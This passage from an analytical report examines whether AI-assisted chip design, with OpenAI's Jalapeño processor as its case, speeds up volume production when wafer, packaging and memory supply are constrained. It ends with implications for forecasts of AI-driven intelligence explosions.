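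Broadcom's experience probably saved a lot of time. Futurum points out that Broadcom had spent a decade developing advanced packaging, largely for Google's TPUs, so OpenAI didn't have to invent a package for its first chip. In Broadcom's September 2026 earnings call, transcribed in Statementdog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2026), chief executive Hock Tan said Broadcom was already shipping one version of Google's newest TPU, while MediaTek's version, which was started earlier, was behind. Tan was praising his own company, and the two versions are different chips, but the example suggests the choice of partner can noticeably change a schedule.

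Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware program, told an industry forum that his engineers set hundreds of agents to work overnight on verification, timing and area, according to Futurum. The agents read the logs, look for the cause of a problem and adjust the tool settings. As with automated tool tuning, the next round of work doesn't have to wait for an engineer, which could shorten the critical path considerably.

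OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a more modest estimate of the time saved, far below nine months. Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations* reports that he thinks the models took weeks off the schedule and that human designers could have found the same improvements. A saving of six weeks, for example, would be about 4% of the time to volume. Brockman was talking about optimizing components that people had already improved, so his estimate may leave out the time that agents saved in verification.

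OpenAI's second-generation chip may provide better evidence. Futurum suggests watching whether it tapes out faster than the first. In September, Tan said it was approaching tape-out. A tape-out around the end of 2026 would come about 13 months after Jalapeño's, but calculating the design time would also require OpenAI to disclose when the design began. The team is also more experienced this time, so even a clearly shorter design time wouldn't be due to AI alone.

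### The comparison with Nvidia's Rubin

Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of AI processors, is a good comparison for Jalapeño because it reached the factory at almost the same time. Nvidia completed the tape-out of Rubin's CoWoS design in October 2025, a month before OpenAI. According to Shan and colleagues, Rubin and Jalapeño both use TSMC's N3P process, compute dies of similar size and HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory.

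| | Rubin | Jalapeño |
|---|---|---|
| Tape-out of the CoWoS design | October 2025 | November 2025 |
| State in late August 2026 | starting to ship to customers | engineering samples |
| From tape-out to first customer shipments or deployment | about 10 months | about 13 months, if on schedule |

The gap at this stage is only about three months. Comparing Rubin's first shipments with the bulk of Jalapeño's output in late 2027 would be misleading, because Nvidia's ramp had only just begun too. The maturity of the manufacturing process alone can't explain even the smaller gap, since both companies use the same process.

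Tan said in September that Broadcom had shipped Jalapeño during the quarter that ended on 2 August. These were probably engineering samples, because Tan spoke of "production shipments" for Google's and Meta's chips but only of "shipments" for OpenAI's. His statement therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the table.

### Why most of the output comes so late

The second stepping, B0, is the explanation for the delay that best fits the dates. Jalapeño's first version worked well enough for OpenAI to publish benchmarks, but B0 is more efficient, so OpenAI has good reason to wait for it before ordering in quantity. If fabrication takes the typical 120 days and packaging and testing take six weeks, wafers started in late August 2026 would become finished chips in early February 2027. OpenAI would then have to test them before a large increase in production, which would explain a delay until spring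 but not until the end of the year. OpenAI may also have made B0 because it already had to wait for other reasons.

Financing is another well-supported explanation. In May 2026, Broadcom would finance the roughly $18 billion first phase of production only if Microsoft agreed to buy about 40% of the chips. Microsoft hadn't agreed, according to The Decoder's *Broadcom reportedly won't build OpenAI's custom chip unless Microsoft buys 40 percent*. Stocktwits' *AVGO Stock Drops After Financing Deal With OpenAI For Custom Chips Hits* reports that this phase covered 1.3 gigawatts. The same amount is now planned for 2027.

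Wafers have to enter the fab by about late July for the chips to be ready by the end of December, so a financing dispute in May could easily have delayed the first large orders. In June, Broadcom set up a financing platform with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to fund computing capacity for OpenAI and Anthropic. The first $35 billion went to a deployment for Anthropic. Broadcom hasn't said how the dispute affected Jalapeño's schedule.

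Some evidence also suggests that supply was limited. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI wanted more computing power sooner than Broadcom could deliver. In September, Tan said Broadcom had secured enough supply to double its AI revenue in 2027, but that demand was even higher. Neither statement identifies wafers as the problem.

A rough calculation suggests that OpenAI doesn't need many wafers. A two-rack Jalapeño system holds 128 chips and draws about 160 kilowatts, so 1.3 gigawatts would power about a million chips. Like the 32-core chip in the yield example above, Jalapeño can tolerate some defective cores. If each wafer holds about 65 dies and 85% of them are usable, a million chips require about 19,000 wafers, or 1,600 a month over a year. That is about 5% of the capacity reported for TSMC's N2 process at the end of 2025. However, other customers may have reserved most of the N3P capacity,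 and the calculation covers only the compute dies.

Packaging could be a tighter limit. Futurum calls CoWoS and related packaging the industry's chokepoint and warns that Jalapeño has to compete with Google's and Meta's chips for the same lines. Substrates, the small circuit boards underneath packaged chips, are also in short supply, and Broadcom expects a factory in Singapore to ease that shortage in its 2027 financial year. These are general shortages, though, and Futurum says only that packaging could delay Jalapeño, not that it has.

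CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026) reports that memory shortages can delay the deployment of Broadcom's products. But Rubin needs HBM4 too, so a shortage would explain the difference only if Nvidia had secured a better supply. None of these reports gives the two companies' memory orders.

Software is a weak explanation. OpenAI still listed it as unfinished in August, but also reported that its engineers, with help from AI, had brought three more models to high performance on Jalapeño within two months. Shan and colleagues saw throughput more than double in some tests in less than two weeks. They suspect that Rubin's software is less mature, partly because Nvidia hadn't let them run similar tests, but Nvidia is shipping Rubin anyway.

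Running thousands of racks reliably is a different problem from programming one chip. OpenAI plans to collect reliability data with data centre operators until January 2027, which is a good reason to start with a small deployment. The data centres also have to be ready for the chips. Tan told investors that Broadcom could "ship significantly more" but that its forecast allowed for customers who might not be able to install the chips on time. He was speaking about Broadcom's AI customers in general. If the same is true of OpenAI, some of the wait before late 2027 is due to data centre readiness rather than chip design or manufacturing.

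## Does faster design bring volume production sooner?

By OpenAI's count, Jalapeño took nine months to tape out, but most of its output is still a year away. Its schedule fits a sceptical argument about AI in chip design, which has three premises:

1. Much of the time to volume comes after tape-out.
2. AI shortens the work after tape-out by less than it shortens design.
3. If a finished design has to wait, the company can't recover the time it saved elsewhere.

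Therefore, AI cuts the time to volume by much less than it cuts design time.

Suppose design takes D months and everything after tape-out takes M months. AI cuts design by a share a and the later work by a share b, but the finished design then waits w months for the factory:

cut in time to volume = (aD + bM − w) ÷ (D + M)

In the earlier 36-month example, halving the 18 months of design cuts the total time by 25%. If AI also shortens the later work by 10%, the total time falls by 30%. A six-month wait for the factory would shrink the reduction to 13%.

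### Three kinds of manufacturing bottleneck

People who call manufacturing the bottleneck may mean that the foundry is still learning the process, that each wafer takes months, or that customers have already reserved all the capacity. An earlier tape-out has a different effect in each case.

| What limits production | Effect of an earlier tape-out | What else design AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| The process isn't ready | none until the process enters volume production | supply more test chips, adapt layouts quickly to new rules |
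| Each wafer takes months | chips arrive earlier by the full time saved | avoid respins, use fewer layers |
| Capacity is sold out | none unless the customer has or finds a slot | get more from each wafer, move the design to another supplier |

Even if customers finish their designs early, volume production on TSMC's A14 can't start until the process is ready. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that customers' A14 tape-outs were ahead of schedule, but he still gave 2028 for volume production. He didn't explain why the tape-outs were early, and many of them may be test chips. He said that developing a process like A14, building the capacity and ramping it up takes five to seven years.

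Design AI can help a little during those years. Faster teams could supply more test chips, giving the foundry a wider variety of designs to learn from. A company that can adapt its standard cells overnight, as Nvidia does, also loses less time when the foundry revises its design kit.

If a team tapes out a month earlier and wafers still take 120 days, the chips arrive a month earlier. A long fab cycle makes the saving a smaller percentage of the total time, but doesn't change the number of days saved.

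Design tools might shorten the fab cycle slightly. A wiring layer usually needs at least two masks, one for the wires and one for the connections to the layer below. If better routing eliminated one wiring layer, each wafer would leave the fab about 2.4 days earlier, at 1.2 days per mask layer.

Sold-out capacity and slow wafer processing are separate problems. Rapidus could reach its goal of 50 days per wafer and still have no room for another customer. A half-empty fab could accept new orders immediately but take months to finish them.

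### How scarce capacity is

Wei said in January 2026 that the bottleneck was wafer supply rather than electricity, because TSMC's large cloud customers had planned their power supply five or six years earlier, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*.

The shortage continued through the year. By the second quarter, TSMC could process 160,000 to 175,000 3nm wafers a month, but TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) reported that this didn't fully meet demand and that prices could rise by 15% in the second half. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) described shortages of 3nm and 2nm wafers and of CoWoS packaging. In October, TSMC said it expected even tighter supply in 2027, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*.

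On 4 December, Wei told customers at a ground-breaking ceremony in Arizona that he had no more chips to offer them (東森美洲電視, *台積電鳳凰城P5動土！魏哲家：AI旺產能真的不夠*). He blamed the equipment makers he had invited, "because they did not give us enough tools" (Edser, 2026, *'They did not give us enough tools'*).

Wei was joking, but equipment seems to have become harder to get. In July, TSMC's chief financial officer said the company foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion plans, but by October TSMC was calling equipment supply tight. ASML also warned that month that its planned supply would fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Elfogyott a TSMC szabad gyártási kapacitása* (2026).

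Foundries can't add capacity quickly. AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings*, a summary of TSMC's April call, gives two to three years for building new capacity and another one to two years after that. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC announced its Arizona project in 2020 and that the first fab there was still ramping up in July 2026.

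TSMC is trying to add capacity faster. In October it brought forward production at its second Arizona fab to the third quarter of 2027 and announced an additional 3nm fab in Taiwan for the first half of 2028, according to *台积电法说会* (张雅琦, 2026). The Taiwanese fab is due to start volume production only 15 to 20 months after it was announced. Even on this faster schedule, neither fab will help a customer whose chip is ready today.

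The evidence for packaging is just as direct. Wei said in July that TSMC's packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". The evidence for high-bandwidth memory is weaker. Memory shortages can delay Broadcom's products, and Wei joked that he envied a memory company's 86% gross margin, compared with TSMC's 67.7%. That margin suggests that memory is scarce, but it doesn't show how much of the shortage is in high-bandwidth memory.

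TSMC has reason to emphasize strong demand, since it is asking investors to support up to $64 billion of capital spending in 2026. Customers may also ask for more than they will use. Wei said of their forecasts, "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth." TSMC therefore checks whether its customers' data centres are really under construction and will have power. It estimates that demand still exceeds supply after these checks.

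### How much of the time comes after tape-out

Wei estimates that preparation takes two to three years and the ramp takes one to two, which puts design at 50–75% of the total time. For Jalapeño, design's share is between 26% and 47%, depending on the starting date. Much of the time therefore comes after tape-out, but not always more than half.

On a mature process, design can easily be the longest part of a chip project. Futurum puts the time from tape-out to commercial yield on such processes at three to six months. If design takes 18 months and the later work takes six, halving the design time shortens the project from 24 months to 15, a cut of 37.5%. If the chip also needs a six-month respin, the original project takes 30 months, and the same nine-month saving shortens it by 30%.

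Customers are also more likely to find free capacity on mature processes. Wei said in July that demand for them was "not that strong" outside areas such as power-management chips and image sensors. The sceptical argument is therefore weak for an ordinary control chip in a car or a washing machine. But such chips are often simpler than AI processors, so designing them may take less than 18 months, which leaves less time to save.

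Even when a manufacturing process is mature, faster design may not bring volume production sooner, because wafers can be scarce. TSMC's 3nm technology has been in volume production for years, but a customer can still have trouble getting wafers. A company designing a new AI processor for it may face little delay from yield learning but a long delay from the shortage.

### How much AI can shorten the later work

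AI can save time after tape-out by preventing design errors and by speeding up factory work. The table combines three savings from the earlier examples for a project that lasts 18 months after tape-out, including a 12-month ramp.

| Illustrative improvement | Average time saved |
|---|---|
| Verification tools prevent one full respin in every five projects | 1.6 months |
| Mask computation takes a night instead of two weeks | 0.4 months |
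| Faster diagnosis and planning shorten the ramp by 8% | 1 month |
| Total | 3 months, or 17% of the 18 months |

These assumptions favour AI. No public evidence shows that AI tools prevent respins at this rate, and the production gain Nvidia reports for TSMC is far smaller than a cut from two weeks to one night. The 8% figure for the ramp also assumes that successive experiments on complete wafers determine how long the ramp takes.

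Even so, AI would shorten the later work by only 17%, compared with an assumed 50% for design. The sceptics are therefore probably right about the present. Together, the two savings would cut the whole project by a third, from 36 months to 24.

But more than half of the three months comes from better verification, which is a design tool. If AI spared every project one full respin, it would save eight months, or 44% of the time after tape-out, almost as large a share as the assumed cut in design time. AI could therefore greatly shorten the time after tape-out without making any machine in the fab faster.

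### What a company can do with the time it saves

Suppose a company has reserved wafers from January 2029 and needs to tape out in January 2028. If design takes two years, the team has to start in January 2026. If AI halves the design time, the team can start in January 2026 and let the finished design wait for a year, or start in January 2027.

The later start cuts a year from the time between the start of design and volume production, but it doesn't bring volume production forward. Starting later also lets the architects choose the amount of memory and the types of calculation with another year's knowledge of what customers want to run. This could matter a great deal for AI chips. Wong and colleagues warn that a chip released a year late in a fast-growing market can fail, and outdated requirements can do similar damage to a chip released on time.

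The company may still have to reserve wafers, memory and packaging before it knows the exact size of the chip. If its estimate is wrong, a large company can shift some reserved wafers to another product, but a start-up with a single chip has less room for error.

A company could also release chips more often. Suppose each year of development adds 30% to the computation it gets from a wafer. If it releases a new chip every year, the chip in production has been out for six months on average. With a release every six months, that average falls to three months. If each release delivers its full share of the yearly improvement, the company gets about 7% more computation on average from the same number of wafers.

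A company that released chips twice as often would need twice as many mask sets. If each set costs $30 million and each release uses 60,000 wafers, the masks cost $500 per wafer, which a maker of expensive AI chips could probably afford. A company that sells only a few thousand wafers' worth of each chip would pay far more per wafer. Each new chip also needs its own bring-up and qualification, so a fast design team could leave the test engineers with too much work.

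A finished design may also help a company get capacity. Chen reports that Amazon's cloud business expanded its AI chip tape-outs and received more 3nm capacity, while TSMC adjusted its allocations as customers' orders changed. TSMC may have given Amazon the capacity because Amazon had more designs ready, or Amazon may have reserved the wafers first and then designed chips to use them.

If one customer delays an order, another with a finished design can take its manufacturing slot and reach volume production sooner. But the total number of wafers stays the same and the first customer gets its chips later, so the AI industry as a whole gains only if the second customer's chips are better or more urgently needed.

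Faster design would have a larger effect if it let companies move to suppliers with spare capacity. Wei said in July that switching foundries takes about five years, because a customer needs to understand the technology, make test chips and prepare capacity. Even if he exaggerates to keep his customers, the work is considerable. AI could shorten the design part, but the new foundry's process would still have to be ready.

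Changing the package may be easier. Analysts on the July call asked Wei about EMIB-T, Intel's alternative to TSMC's advanced packaging. He welcomed it because more packaging capacity would help TSMC sell more wafers. If a team could use AI to adapt its chip quickly to an available package, it might ship months before TSMC had room on its packaging lines. The new package would still need to pass reliability tests.

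### More computation from each wafer

A better circuit can be valuable even if the chip comes out on the planned date. Suppose AI makes a block 10% smaller, and the block occupies 30% of an 8 cm² die. The team can shrink the whole die by 3%, to 7.76 cm², or keep it at 8 cm² and fill the free space with more of the improved circuits. The block then has 11% more circuits, because each one takes up 90% of its former area.

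| | Original chip | Smaller die | Same die with more circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die area | 8 cm² | 7.76 cm² | 8 cm² |
| Dies per wafer | 65 | 67 | 65 |
| Yield at 0.1 defects per cm² | 44.9% | 46.0% | 44.9% |
| Working dies per wafer | 29.2 | 30.8 | 29.2 |
| Computation per wafer | 100 | about 106 | up to 111 |

The smaller die gives 5.6% more working chips per wafer. About 3.1% comes from fitting more dies on the wafer, and the rest from the higher yield. At a defect density of 0.4, the Poisson model gives a total gain of 13.5%, so shrinking a large die helps most while the process is immature. The gain is smaller for a chip with spare cores, which can already tolerate some defects.

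The die can't always shrink, because its edges need room for the connections to memory and other chips, and that may determine its size. Adding circuits has limits too. The 11% figure assumes that the block does the chip's main calculations and that memory can supply data fast enough. Extra circuits will help little if the chip already spends much of its time waiting for data, and they also need power and cooling.

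Whether to shrink the die or add circuits to it depends partly on which supplier is short of capacity. Every additional chip needs its own package and memory, so a smaller die gives a company more finished products only if it can get more of both. If packaging or memory is the limit, keeping the die the same size and adding circuits is better because it increases the computation in each package. OpenAI used the area saved on Jalapeño to add circuits.

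When the number of wafers is fixed, a modest improvement to a chip can add more computation than a much earlier launch. Suppose a company gets 100 units of computation a month from its wafers with its old chip and 130 with a new one. Launching the new chip a month earlier adds 30 units in total.

If the company instead launches on the planned date with the smaller die, it gains another 5.6%, or about 7.3 units a month. Over two years of production, this adds up to 175 units, almost as many as it would gain by launching the original design six months early.

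TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by a mid to high single-digit percentage each year, according to 박. A 5.6% gain per wafer is similar to a year's growth in capacity, but only for the chips that contain the improved block. TSMC can also raise output without building a new fab. It told investors in July that it was getting more wafers from existing fabs and converting 5nm equipment to make 3nm wafers. AI in the factory could add to these gains, even if it didn't shorten the development of a new chip.

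### Why chip companies still want faster design

AMD and OpenAI have both advertised short design cycles, and the commercial case for them is strong. Wong and colleagues write that a three-month delay can cost billions of dollars, which is plausible for a large AI chip. If the first phase of Jalapeño brings in $18 billion over a year, a three-month delay postpones $4.5 billion of sales. The company loses less than that if customers wait, but more if a competitor takes the orders for several years.

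Wong and colleagues also describe a "massive bottleneck" at the design stage. They estimate that chip complexity grows by about 50% a year, while design productivity grows by about 20%. At these rates, the labour needed to design a new chip increases by about 25% a year and doubles in just over three years. The industry has too few young engineers, and a third of US semiconductor workers are over 55.

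If AI doubled productivity once, it would offset about three years of this growth. That could be essential to keep design times from getting longer, even if no chip came out sooner than today. It could also let smaller companies design chips they couldn't otherwise afford.

This is consistent with the evidence of a manufacturing shortage, because design and manufacturing can both be bottlenecks at once. A lack of engineers limits the number and complexity of new designs, while a lack of wafers limits how many chips customers can buy. A company with a poor chip needs better design even if it has reserved plenty of wafers, and one with an excellent chip still needs the manufacturing capacity to produce it.

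### Feedback through chip technology and chip production

The difference between better chips and more chips also matters for forecasts of AI progress. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes several ways AI could help develop more capable AI. In the chip technology feedback loop, AI improves the quality of chips, and the better chips help train better AI. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories and more chips.

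They expect chip technology to produce results sooner because it doesn't require new fabs. This fits the example of the smaller block, in which a better design gives more computation from the same number of wafers. But their category includes research at TSMC and ASML as well as at Nvidia, so it covers better etching processes as well as better chip designs. They note that such process improvements can increase the number of chips from existing fabs.

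Davidson and colleagues estimate about a 65% chance that the chip technology loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself. Their main evidence is that each doubling of research effort on hardware has historically led to about five doublings in computation per dollar. But much of that progress came from smaller transistors and better manufacturing, so that ratio doesn't measure what AI could achieve by improving circuit designs alone. The 65% estimate also leaves out possible obstacles such as regulation. Their companion note, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), describes its methods and conclusions as rough.

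Davidson and colleagues say factories can start printing a new design within weeks. That is a reasonable estimate of when the first wafers enter the fab, but Jalapeño's first packaged chips arrived about six months after tape-out. Davidson and colleagues also recognize that replacing the existing stock takes much longer. They estimate from Nvidia's sales that manufacturers need about 12 months to make as many AI chips as already exist.

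Suppose a new design gives 10% more computation per wafer and every factory switches to it today. After 12 months, half of all AI chips would have the new design, so total computing power would be only 5% higher than without it. A developer could benefit sooner by using the first new chips for its most important work.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that growth can approach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time, the time it takes to complete one cycle of a feedback loop, rapidly approaches zero. Faster design shortens the cycle, but chips spend 120 days in the fab and another six weeks in packaging and testing, so a cycle that depends on new chips would still take more than five months even if design were instant.
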